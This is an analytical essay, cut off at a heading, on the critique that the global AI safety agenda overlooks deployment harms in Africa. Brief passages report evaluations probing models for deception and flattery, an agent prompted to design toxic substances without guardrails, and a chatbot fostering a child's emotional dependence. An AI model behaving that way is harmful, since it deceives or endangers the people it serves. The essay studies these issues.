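# The critique that the global AI safety agenda overlooks harms in Africa

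## The Geneva Dialogue and the bodies that test AI

In July 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, opened the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) in Geneva. He argued that if countries agree on ways of testing AI systems, measuring risk and assigning responsibility, "safety travels with the technology" (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Three weeks later Liz Orembo replied in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) that his argument assumes an agreed meaning of safety, and that the prevailing meaning leaves out harms that arise where people use AI, many of them in Africa.

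The global AI safety agenda that Orembo criticises consists of what governments, public testing bodies and AI developers choose to test and treat as safety problems, along with the safety problems that international reports cover. She uses "model risk" for danger that comes from what a model can do, such as deceive people or help with a cyberattack. She uses "deployment risk" for danger that comes from how a system, the institution using it and the people affected interact, as when an automated welfare system offers no way to appeal.

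Orembo leads international and regional engagement at Research ICT Africa, which researches digital policy across the continent. She is also a UN AI Fellow, sits on the technical committee drafting Kenya's AI policy and chairs the Africa Tech Policy Summit, so she is involved in some of the processes she writes about. Her organisation prepared for Geneva with a special edition of research and commentary, *AI Futures*, which it said was meant to frame the debate there instead of answering agendas set elsewhere. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* welcomes the Dialogue's work on interoperability, meaning arrangements that let countries compare and rely on each other's rules, tests and records, on the condition that African delegations arrive with a common position built on the African Union's Continental AI Strategy.

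### The Dialogue

The plan for a UN forum on AI goes back to 2023, when Guterres convened a High-Level Advisory Body on AI. According to Research ICT Africa, the advisers found that governments were cooperating more on AI but had left out the countries of the Global South. They recommended a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a recurring policy dialogue to draw on it. Member states wrote both into the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. The Assembly settled the details eleven months later in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

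Under that resolution, the Dialogue is a place for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share experience. It deals only with civilian AI and meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. It has no power to bind anyone, but in Research ICT Africa's reading it can set the agenda and help states arrive at voluntary norms. Its regular written product is a summary by two Co-Chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The Dialogue can therefore encourage, but not require, the alignment on testing that Guterres asked for.

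The Dialogue does not replace the smaller groups, such as the G7, the G20 and the OECD, where much of the earlier international work on AI took place. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, calls it the first universal forum on AI governance with a General Assembly mandate, where states can compare and contest the approaches those groups have produced.

The resolution lists seven topics, which the organisers grouped into four thematic clusters:

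- opportunities and implications, including the cultural and linguistic ones;
- AI divides, meaning gaps in access, skills and digital infrastructure;
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, with interoperability as its theme;
- human rights, together with transparency, accountability and human oversight.

The resolution lists the development of safe systems and the compatibility of governance approaches as separate items, but the United Nations page on the themes shows that the organisers merged them into the third cluster. Orembo reports that, as a result, the safety session dealt with how to make national frameworks compatible and spent little effort on what safety is. Language, discrimination and the right to challenge a decision all had a place in Geneva under other headings. However, according to the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the safety and human rights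 discussions were scheduled for the same three hours of 7 July, so a delegate could not attend both.

Governments and other groups also came with different priorities. The organisers gathered more than 1,500 written submissions in the six months before the meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's telecommunications agency. Most other groups put safety first. An analysis in EJIL: Talk! found that access to AI technology and the ability to govern it were also the recurring theme of the statements made in Geneva. It found no reference to human rights in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. So the states whose citizens Orembo has in mind did not, as a bloc, describe the problem in terms of rights.

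Delegations from 163 countries attended the Geneva Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The United States stayed away from the launch meeting in September 2025, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes, and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him repeating the point at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

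The United States took part in the Geneva Dialogue at working level. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) records that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke there about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* can give the impression that the country was absent, because it describes Trump administration officials as "notably absent" from that week's gatherings, along with the heads of the leading American AI labs. The low rank of the US representation matters for any plan to test AI jointly. About three quarters of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States, and a joint testing regime without Washington's support would lack the home government of many of the companies whose models it would test.

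Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) reports that the Geneva Co-Chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, released their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views converging: the promise of AI for development, weighed against its risks; persistent divides in infrastructure and skills; the protection of human rights and especially of children; and the need for governments, companies and institutions to work together. The list includes neither a shared definition of safety nor a common method of testing.

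The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as Co-Chairs. Their task is harder than their predecessors', because the resolution requires them to hold consultations among governments and agree "common understandings on priority areas". The Dialogue's future after New York is uncertain. The resolution mentions annual meetings but names venues only for 2026 and 2027. The General Assembly is to consider the future of the whole arrangement when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027. Participants in a July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues took this to mean that the Dialogue has a mandate for one more meeting.

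### The Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) supplies the Dialogue with evidence. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. More than 2,600 people applied through an open call, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them for the General Assembly to appoint. The resolution calls for a balance of regions and of men and women, allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, bars UN employees, and requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. All five UN regional groups, including the African group, have members on the Panel. Its Co-Chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

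The Panel's mandate is to synthesise and analyse existing research, in reports that inform policy without prescribing it. The Panel does not run its own tests, so where few researchers have studied how an AI system behaves in a Kenyan clinic or a Nigerian loan office, it has little to synthesise, however well balanced its membership.

The United Nations (2026) released the Panel's preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before Bengio and Ressa presented it in Geneva, and expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. The preliminary report covers seven domains, including health, agriculture, human rights, child safety and the trajectory of AI science, so its scope is much wider than that of the bodies that test models. The Co-Chairs chose not to make policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the Panel's work. Orembo uses the report's findings to support her case.

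### Frontier models and safety evaluations

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, translate a leaflet and answer a medical question. As the technology advances, a model that counted as frontier two years ago may now be ordinary. Many AI systems were never frontier models. For example, a lender's credit-scoring system may be a fairly simple statistical program, and tests designed for frontier models would probably not examine it.

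A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system can do, or does, something harmful. Evaluators might test whether a model can help with a cyberattack by giving it a copy of a computer network, the tools a human intruder would use and a file to reach, then recording how far it gets. They might instead test what a model does by sending it several hundred requests for dangerous instructions and counting the refusals.

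*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), outlines guidance for independent evaluators that an international network of government testing bodies completed in July 2026. The guidance covers the usual steps in testing a model. Evaluators begin by defining what the test should find out and choosing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They control the settings under which the model produces its answers, and how they score them, so that results from two laboratories are comparable. They then adjust the prompts and tools over several rounds until the model performs about as well as it can, a step called "capability elicitation". Without it, a clumsy test could make a dangerous model look harmless. Logs of each run help evaluators tell a real failure from a bug in the test.

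The institutes regard two questions as open that will matter to anyone relying on a foreign result: whether to test the model alone or the whole system around it, and how much to disclose. Singapore's institute has published advice on testing whole systems, which involves identifying the relevant risks and building a realistic test environment. Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible but would withhold some material, such as test questions about chemical or biological weapons, because publication could help an attacker or let the questions leak into a model's training data. A country that did not take part in such a test would have to accept some of it on trust.

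### Safety institutes and their network

A safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models. Governments began to set them up around the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Several no longer have "safety" in their names. The British body became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). France has a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. Canada and Singapore still use "safety" in the names of their institutes.

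Their network, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has also changed its name. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The ten members in July 2026, which did not include China or India, were Kenya, Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, the United States, Britain, France and the European Union.

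Members do not all want the same thing from the network. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the United States wants technical practices that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. These aims are quite different from the common baselines for frontier systems that Guterres called for.

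The institutes depend on the companies for access to models. Orembo describes these arrangements as voluntary, and the American ones fit her description. CAISI's predecessor reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and CAISI announced agreements on testing before release with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. A US executive order of June 2026 added a second voluntary channel, through which developers can give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not mention testing and gives NIST only a consultative role, so it is unclear whether the new access will feed CAISI's evaluations. They also report that a US government hold on the release of one model, Fable 5, led several partner countries to seek reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models.

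All these agreements are between companies and the US government. NIST and AISI describe the network as a place where members work out evaluation methods, and neither mentions a right for one member to examine models that another is testing. Membership therefore gives a useful say in how models are tested, but does not include access to the models themselves.

Kenya joined the network at its launch in San Francisco, where its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represented the only African country in the group, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. But Kenya had no institute of its own in July 2025, University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) reports. University of Cape Town's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* found that no other African state had one either, and that only Kenya, Ghana, Morocco,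 Rwanda and South Africa had meaningful activity on AI safety. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) made the same complaint that September. In July 2026 Orembo credited Kenya for joining the network and for a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which the Communications Authority supervises new AI applications, but she wrote that the country still needed the technical capacity to evaluate the frontier systems it imports.

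## The case for common testing across borders

Guterres put safety first among four priorities in Geneva, ahead of human rights, capacity and transparency. In the official United Nations text, he argues that if governments align on testing, risk and responsibility, a country that receives an AI system from abroad can rely on what others have already learned about it. Without this alignment, he warns of a patchwork of incompatible rules that raises costs, divides the world and "protects no one".

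Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and a shared resolve to hold systems with global reach to standards that deserve global trust. A baseline would be a minimum standard that a frontier model must meet wherever people use it. Common methods would let a regulator in Nairobi read a test report from London and know how the testers arrived at the score. Guterres did not say who would write the baselines or what would happen to a model that fell short. Six months earlier, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had also proposed a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and tied it to fairer access to the technology and respect for national sovereignty.

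The only test Guterres described in any detail was for children. He called for an AI Child Safety Pledge, under which no company would deploy a system accessible to children without child-specific testing and independent oversight. Because this test depends on who uses the system, it would apply to a cheap homework helper as much as to a frontier model, so his idea of safety was somewhat wider than his phrase about frontier systems suggests.

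Guterres had made an earlier version of the argument, with more emphasis on trade, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The Statesman's *UN chief Guterres calls for Science-led global AI governance* (2026) quotes him saying that with shared benchmarks a start-up in New Delhi could "scale globally with confidence". A firm that faces a different test in every market has to pay for each one, which small firms in developing countries can least afford. In the same remarks, which UN News' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026) also covers, he warned that incompatible policies and standards would "raise costs, weaken safety, and widen divides". By July he had dropped the start-up example and added the assignment of responsibility to the list of things on which countries should align. That addition matters more to the people AI is used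 on, because a patient injured by a system that tested well still needs to know whom to hold to account.

In August 2026, after Orembo's reply, Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* returned to the exporter's side, arguing that common evaluation methods would let developers, particularly in countries with less technology of their own, show that they comply with several sets of rules without paying for repeated certification. Buyers would also benefit, because according to Tech Policy Press' *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability*, people cannot confidently rely on an AI application from anywhere when safety, fairness and privacy rules vary widely between countries.

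### Adapters and linked sandboxes

Reuters' *UN chief warns AI is developing faster than rules can keep up* (2026) read the Geneva speech as a call for "globally harmonised rules". The Dialogue's safety session the next morning had a more modest aim. In the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript of the session, a facilitator from the World Intellectual Property Organization calls harmonisation "neither realistic nor entirely necessary" and compares AI governance to electricity. Countries have different plugs and voltages, but a traveller's laptop works in all of them because manufacturers and standards bodies have developed adapters, common standards and interfaces that people trust.

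Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, set out four problems with fragmented AI regulation. Developers can move their activities to countries with weaker oversight, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. When a system has passed through several countries before it harms someone, it is hard to determine which law applies and who is responsible. Complying with many rulebooks is hardest for small firms, researchers and developers from low-income countries. States with little capacity to regulate may have to choose between adopting a dominant framework that does not fit local conditions and losing access to data flows, trade and investment.

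The last of these drawbacks also complicates the argument for Gill's side. A common baseline would spare weaker states the choice only if they had helped write it, because a baseline written solely by the countries that already test frontier models would be another dominant framework.

Gill's main practical example was a network of regulatory sandboxes like Kenya's, which regulators in different countries would use to run pilots across borders, evaluate models and share the evidence. This part of the programme depends least on foreign results, because the receiving country's own regulator can take part in the testing. Such networks are largely untried. Datasphere Initiative's *Advancing Global AI Governance* (2025) reports that researchers had mapped 66 sandbox initiatives by March 2025, but that collaboration across borders was still at an early stage. Even for the European Union, where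 member states share an AI law, *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes ecosystem* was still recommending joint sandboxes as a way to save administrative effort and stop firms from choosing the most lenient regulator.

Gill also warned that a test result can go out of date. He cited work by the AI Governance for Humanity Lab, which his office opened in May 2026, according to the United Nations' *UN launches AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia* (2026). The work pointed to a shift from overseeing fixed models to governing whole systems whose behaviour may change, especially AI agents, which use software tools and carry out tasks in many steps. A certificate issued before release is only a start for such systems, and countries would have to keep exchanging evidence afterwards.

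An adviser from the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry told the session that regulators have no shared infrastructure for reporting incidents, so a lesson from a failure in one country may not reach another before the same failure happens there. For African governments, sharing such lessons is perhaps the most persuasive part of the case, because a country with no safety institute of its own can still act on a warning, and receiving one takes few resources. A member of the Panel said that fragmentation hurts developing countries most, because they rely on systems that they cannot inspect, audit or adapt to their own cultures.

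On the first panel, a representative of the European Data Protection Supervisor wanted to go further than adapters and have countries agree on some basic safety and ethical rules that apply everywhere, as civil aviation rules do in both Kabul and New York. The Emirati adviser feared that a single standard would sink to the lowest common denominator, and preferred compatibility only in the components that matter most.

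### Costa Rica's minimum

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, chaired the session with Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. Bogantes wanted a common way to prove that countries and companies follow their existing principles. She rejected uniform regulation. Because 5G networks reach 70 per cent of people in Asia-Pacific but 12 per cent in Africa, she said, rules that assume advanced connectivity would reproduce inequality. But she also said that national context must not excuse systems whose safety evidence nobody else can compare.

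Her proposal was "minimal viable interoperability", with five components for countries to advance before the 2027 Dialogue. Suppose that a hospital in Accra is considering a triage tool that a regulator in Singapore has already examined. The components would work roughly as follows:

- **Shared terminology:** officials in both countries mean the same thing by "incident" or "audit".
- **Comparable risk classifications:** Ghana can tell which of its own risk categories corresponds to the one Singapore used.
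- **Consistent documentation:** the file records the facts Ghana needs, such as which version the testers examined and with what data.
- **Interoperable incident reporting:** if the tool misjudges patients in Accra, the report reaches Singapore in a form its regulator can use, and the other way round.
- **Multilingual evaluation methods:** testers can examine the tool in Twi as well as English and compare the results.

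Countries would meanwhile work towards mutual recognition of tests, audits and certificates, and could phase all this in according to their capacity. The five components alone would make evidence comparable, but would not oblige anyone to accept it. Mutual recognition would save the most money, because Ghana could accept Singapore's result instead of repeating the test. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) similarly outlines interoperability as mutual recognition alongside aligned definitions and risk categories.

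Chatham House endorses the proposal as a set of technical, "not overtly political" measures that countries could build even as geopolitical tension rises. That is too optimistic about risk classification. The Emirati adviser observed that no two regulators mean the same thing by "high-risk AI". The EU sorts systems largely by use, the American approach is mostly voluntary and differs by sector, and some other countries require developers to register algorithms and label content. The same model can therefore be high-risk in one place and lightly regulated in another. Whether to class a lender's scoring system as high-risk is a political choice about how much to protect borrowers, which a conversion table between two countries' categories does not settle.

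The May deadline is also close, and the UN Innovation Network's abstract of the Geneva Co-Chairs' summary mentions interoperability only as a general aim. Chatham House concedes that the UN cannot impose any of this on the United States or China. It expects shared baselines to work best among other countries, but few of those countries build frontier models.

### Matching one set of rules to another

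Two speakers on the first panel had already tried to connect different AI frameworks. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, said that Japanese officials and colleagues from countries in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), particularly Singapore, have been comparing the G7's Hiroshima AI Process with ASEAN's framework for advanced AI models. The Hiroshima process has a voluntary code of conduct, under which developers assess and reduce risks and disclose how they manage them. The officials found some gaps and many more similarities, though Iida gave no figures. He attributed most of the gaps to social or cultural differences, and he thought that other national or regional frameworks could be compared in the same way.

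Infosys, an Indian technology services company that has to comply with rules all over the world, expected to build an AI model that would automatically map one set of requirements onto another, but Syed Ahmed of the company reported that this did not work. One problem was the word "transparency". Ahmed said that in standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) it means that a company can explain its model, while in the EU's AI Act it means that the company can supply enough evidence, including system logs. A quick automatic comparison will match the two because their broad intention is the same. But by Ahmed's account, a company with an explainable model and no logs would meet the ISO requirement and fail the European one.

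His remedy was to go two or three levels further down, to the individual controls, the specific measures a company has to put in place. Experts would map these one by one and record the links in a shared database, on which everyone could build their adapters. He said a shared vocabulary alone was "not going to cut it". That warning applies directly to the first item on Costa Rica's list, and Bogantes seems to have accepted it, since she called in her closing summary for "granular mapping" between legal requirements, technical controls and evidence of compliance.

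Iida's encouraging result is compatible with Ahmed's discouraging one. Iida compared voluntary frameworks, and official texts on AI tend to agree about aims. Ahmed examined what a company must do, on which there is less agreement. A government that wants to rely on a foreign safety test needs agreement at that level of detail, because two institutes can both report that a model is "safe" after asking it different questions and counting different answers as failures.

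### What a test result carries with it

Bogantes thought the evidence now available was not good enough to share. "Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence," she said, a remark Orembo later took up. By her figures, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and the rest of the world 13. She argued that the countries and companies with the most computing power also have more influence over which risks testers measure, which benchmarks and languages they use, and whose certificates count. She added that models often perform less safely in languages with little digital text, and asked for evaluation to include the Indigenous and Creole languages of her region.

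Research on interoperability is narrow in some of the same ways. United Nations University's *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* lists insufficient engagement from the Global South as an obstacle to progress, but its country studies are of China, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. So the people who want common testing know that the evidence is lopsided, and several developing countries complained about this imbalance later in the session. Finlay, summing up, called interoperability necessary for safety but not sufficient.

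The case for shared testing, however, assumes that a test result means the same thing where the system is used as where it was tested. That is reasonable for some results, since a model that can write working attack code in London can also write it in Lagos. But a triage tool's accuracy depends much more on the patients, the language they speak and how the nurse uses its answer. The comparison with electricity has a similar weakness. A plug adapter changes the shape of the pins but not the voltage, and a laptop works safely abroad only because its manufacturer built the charger for both voltages. In aviation, too, the common rules cover crews, airports and maintenance as well as the aircraft.

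Costa Rica's components would help with this up to a point. Consistent documentation would show the hospital in Accra that nobody had tested the tool in Twi, and a multilingual method would show testers how to do so. Someone would still have to test the tool with Ghanaian patients and nurses before the hospital knew whether it was safe to use there.

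## Orembo's argument that safety is being defined too narrowly

Whether an untested triage tool in Accra is a safety problem depends on what people mean by safety, and Orembo's reply to Guterres turns on that definition. It is a short opinion piece that makes its points in a loose order. Put in sequence, the argument runs as follows:

1. Countries can coordinate on AI safety only if they agree on what safety is.
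2. Most present efforts measure model risk, such as a model's ability to deceive people or help with a biological attack.
3. Many of the harms that Africans experience are deployment risks. Risk is "relational", meaning that it depends on the system, the institution using it and the society around them, and not on the code alone.
4. A model can therefore pass every frontier safety evaluation and still do harm in another country, because its surroundings have changed even though the model has not.
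5. Governance tools such as risk tiers and transparency reports assume courts, regulators, written records and a press that can turn a disclosure into consequences. Where these are missing, the tools stop working or bring new harms.
6. Countries that cannot test imported systems depend on evidence made elsewhere, so deployment risks stay under-measured.

Orembo concludes that coordinating on the prevailing definition of safety would spread its omissions, and that systems certified as safe in one part of the world would go on causing preventable harm in others.

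Orembo concedes that frontier dangers are legitimate concerns that deserve serious attention, that global coordination is necessary, and that institutions in the Global North are not perfect either. She also places some of the responsibility on governments outside the network of safety institutes, which she says deny themselves a part in shaping the agenda and a chance to test foreign systems. This overstates what they would gain, since membership brings no right to examine another member's models. The title's claim that the agenda "cannot see" African harms is stronger than the text, which says such failures "rarely" appear in frontier evaluations.

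Orembo does not claim that attention to frontier dangers causes the neglect, but others do. The journal article *AI and the falling sky* argues that existential risk draws attention away from present threats because it grabs headlines. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments, 10,800 people read headlines about AI as a catastrophe, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Respondents were much more concerned about the immediate risks. However, the experiments measured what people worry about after reading a headline, while Orembo's complaint is about what institutes spend their time testing.

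### Earlier work at Research ICT Africa

Orembo's colleagues have been making parts of this argument for some time. In *Towards Tech Self-Determination* (2024), Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa called for an African AI safety institute that would look beyond technical assessment to how algorithms change power and economic opportunity. He wrote that almost all the digital technology Africa uses comes from abroad, and that its built-in standards act as a "shadow regulation" that leaves Africans with little direct control.

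Timcke also co-wrote *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), whose first authors are from the Global Center on AI Governance. The paper defines AI safety broadly, to include ethical, socioeconomic and environmental harms. But he and his co-authors sorted Africa's risks into the three categories of the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by Yoshua Bengio: malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks. They called that report the gold standard in the field, and they readily fit police cameras in Uganda and election disinformation in Kenya into its categories. Their complaint was that Africans had contributed little to the debate. So the international definition of safety may already be wider than Orembo suggests, in which case the narrowness lies more in what people test.

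At a webinar in September 2025 on the same paper, Timcke said that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some". According to Research ICT Africa's account of the event, Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI said he had prompted an AI agent to design toxic substances without guardrails, and warned that people were not taking the danger seriously enough. Timcke agreed that Africa should not neglect it. Orembo's concession about frontier dangers is therefore consistent with what her organisation had said before.

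The emphasis on justice comes from a wider programme. Research ICT Africa's *Just AI Framework of Inquiry*, by Pria Chetty and Araba Sey, sets out nine lines of inquiry for judging whether an AI system is just, ranging from structural inequality to environmental sustainability. In Research ICT Africa's *Beyond fairness* (2026), part of the special edition before Geneva, Kola Ijasan asks who owns the infrastructure, who controls the data and who captures the value. He argues that much of the policy debate begins too late, when a system already exists and all that remains is to make it transparent and auditable, and that the more urgent question in Africa may be whether anyone should have designed it that way at all.

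Orembo keeps the idea that risk arises from the conditions in which people make and use AI, but she expresses it in the testers' terms of risk categories, evaluations, benchmarks and evidence. This gives a safety institute something it can act on, but it leaves out most of what Ijasan asks, because evaluations cannot settle questions such as who ought to own a country's data centres.

### The line between model risk and deployment risk

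Premise 1 is conceptual, and it is too strong as stated. Britain and Kenya could compare results on whether a model helps to design a pathogen while disagreeing about whether a refused loan is a safety issue. Orembo needs only the weaker claim that passing a narrow set of tests does not make a system safe in general. Guterres's phrase about safety travelling with the technology invites the inference that it does. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives another reason to resist that inference. Putting many different harms under the word "safety" may unite a research community, but many of them have no fixed meaning outside a particular setting. For example, whether a sentence is hate speech depends on who is speaking and to whom.

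*Safe for Whom?* (2025) supports Orembo's claim that most efforts measure model risk, at least as far as method goes. According to its review, most safety evaluations test a model under controlled conditions, for abilities such as assisting a network intrusion and for tendencies such as flattery, deception or bias. They generally leave out the user, the interface and the purpose. But Orembo counts discrimination as a deployment risk, even though these evaluations test for bias. Her distinction between model risk and deployment risk conflates the kind of harm testers look for with where they look for it. A bias test on an isolated model addresses a harm she cares about, but a Kenyan bank can learn little from it about discrimination against its own customers.

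If risk is relational, a model can pass its tests and still do harm, and showing that this is possible requires no African evidence. The point also predates the essay. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) argued that a test of capability is a proxy for the harm people experience, which also depends on human behaviour and on the structures around the system. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, used phishing as an example. A phishing email is an ordinary email, and the malicious part is the web page or attachment it leads to, which the model has no access to. To make a model refuse all such requests, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails.

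But Orembo classifies cyber threats, which include phishing, as model risk. If a model's help with an attack becomes dangerous only through the attacker's plans and the target's defences, model risk is relational too. The two terms describe two places to look for the cause of a harm, and many harms have causes in both.

Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, treat even the gravest risks from frontier models in this way. They analyse a risk as a combination of a hazard (the source of danger), a vulnerability (a weakness that lets the danger do damage) and exposure (how much people and systems come into contact with the hazard). They give the example of the World Health Organization's malaria campaign of the 1950s and 1960s, which used much the same eradication strategy in places with very different health systems. The hazard was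 the same everywhere, but the campaign failed in Africa, where public health services were weak and malaria was widespread. They argue that safety evaluators who consider only the model could make the same mistake.

Some evidence from another field indicates that models which look safe in tests do harm in practice. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, traces most of the harm to the setting, the institution, the design of the interaction and deliberate misuse. In one example, a chatbot makes a child emotionally dependent over several weeks. Evaluators score one turn of a conversation at a time, so they may find nothing wrong with any single reply. The study shows that the mechanism Orembo describes is real, but it cannot show how often well-tested models do harm, because it includes only cases that went wrong.

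Language failures are the hardest case for Orembo's distinction. She lists them among the deployment risks, but a model that mistranslates medical instructions into a neglected language would make the same mistake in a London laboratory if someone tested that language there. The weakness was in the model, and the testers missed it because they chose other languages.

Ireri and colleagues similarly find no form of misalignment (the failure of a model to follow human intentions) that is specific to Africa. Developers everywhere use the same training methods and model designs, so Africa is more likely to expose weaknesses that exist everywhere. This happens through "distributional shift", a gap between the data a model learned from and the data it processes in use.

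Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that studying models makes sense when people rely too much on flawed medical or legal advice. Cullen (2024) replied to them in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements for either side do not help. This seems right for translation. Developers can improve the model and testers can add the language to their tests, but the damage from any remaining error depends on the setting. A nurse who reads both languages may catch it, while a patient alone with a phone probably will not.

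Orembo's other three examples are a credit-scoring system that excludes informal workers, a digital identity programme that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse and an automated welfare system with no way to appeal. She names no country, supplier or date for any of them, so they illustrate her category without showing how common the harm is. For her translation example, by contrast, she cites the Panel, which reported that machines had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". The identity and welfare examples fit her category best. An automated welfare system can calculate every payment correctly and still give people no way to appeal, which no test of the software would reveal.

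However, none of these three systems has to contain a frontier model, and a system that never underwent a frontier evaluation cannot be an example of premise 4. The essay contains two arguments. The first is that frontier models need better tests, because current tests show too little about how the models will behave in African clinics and languages. The second is that much of the harm comes from ordinary systems that frontier testers never examine. A government could accept the second argument and answer that lending rules, data protection and administrative law already exist to deal with those harms.

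Orembo does not say outright why such failures should count as AI safety. The best reason is probably that the label influences what public institutes test and what delegates discuss. But widening the list of harms would not be enough to include these systems. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* includes almost every kind of harm in its definition but limits the field to frontier AI models, though it later discusses facial recognition cameras.

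### Disclosure without consequences

Premise 5 concerns what happens after a test. Suppose a lender publishes a transparency report showing that its system turns down most applicants who have no payslips. The report helps a market trader only if a journalist or campaigner reads it, a regulator has the power to investigate, and a court can order a change. The trader may also need records to show that she could have repaid the loan. If any of these is missing, she is no better off, even though the lender has followed the rule.

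This causal claim is plausible, but Orembo cites no case of an instrument that worked in one country and failed in another. She also points out that Africa's 54 countries differ enormously in institutional capacity, so the premise must hold more strongly in some than in others. The evidence is better for physical conditions, which she includes in the "safe background" that frameworks assume. According to Ireri and colleagues, only 40 per cent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal coverage. A rule that a clinician must check every AI recommendation is less effective where there is often no clinician to do it.

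In the essay, Orembo mostly attributes the weakness of institutions to a lack of resources. She was more critical of African governments in the explainer she wrote for Research ICT Africa before Geneva, where she said some of them undermine democratic processes by both regulating and deploying AI. A ministry that runs an automated welfare system has little reason to want an independent body that can overrule it, and more money would not change that. Orembo therefore called in the explainer for independent domestic oversight and redress, a demand much less prominent in the essay.

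Premise 5 should have had more space, because it also limits Orembo's own remedy. She wants Africa to produce its own safety evidence, preferably through a regional institute. The institute's findings would be disclosures like any others, so even if it proved that a scoring system excludes market traders, it would still need a regulator or a court to make the lender stop. African testing would answer the complaint about evidence in premise 6, but not the complaint about consequences.

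Part of premise 6 is true almost by definition, since a country that cannot test a system must rely on other people's results or do without. The premise also makes the factual claim that those results can mislead. Orembo supports this with the Panel's preliminary report, which by her account found AI systems least predictable in the low-resource environments where much of the Global South lives. That is good support, though it comes from a UN body that reports to the Dialogue, whose view of safety she thinks is too narrow.

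If deployment risks are under-measured, as Orembo claims, it is also difficult for her to show how large they are. If few people have counted the workers whom scoring systems turn away, there are no figures to compare with the risk of a cyberattack. Both Orembo and a sceptic who thinks the harm is small would expect these figures to be missing, so their absence doesn't support either view.

### Slow violence and the word "existential"

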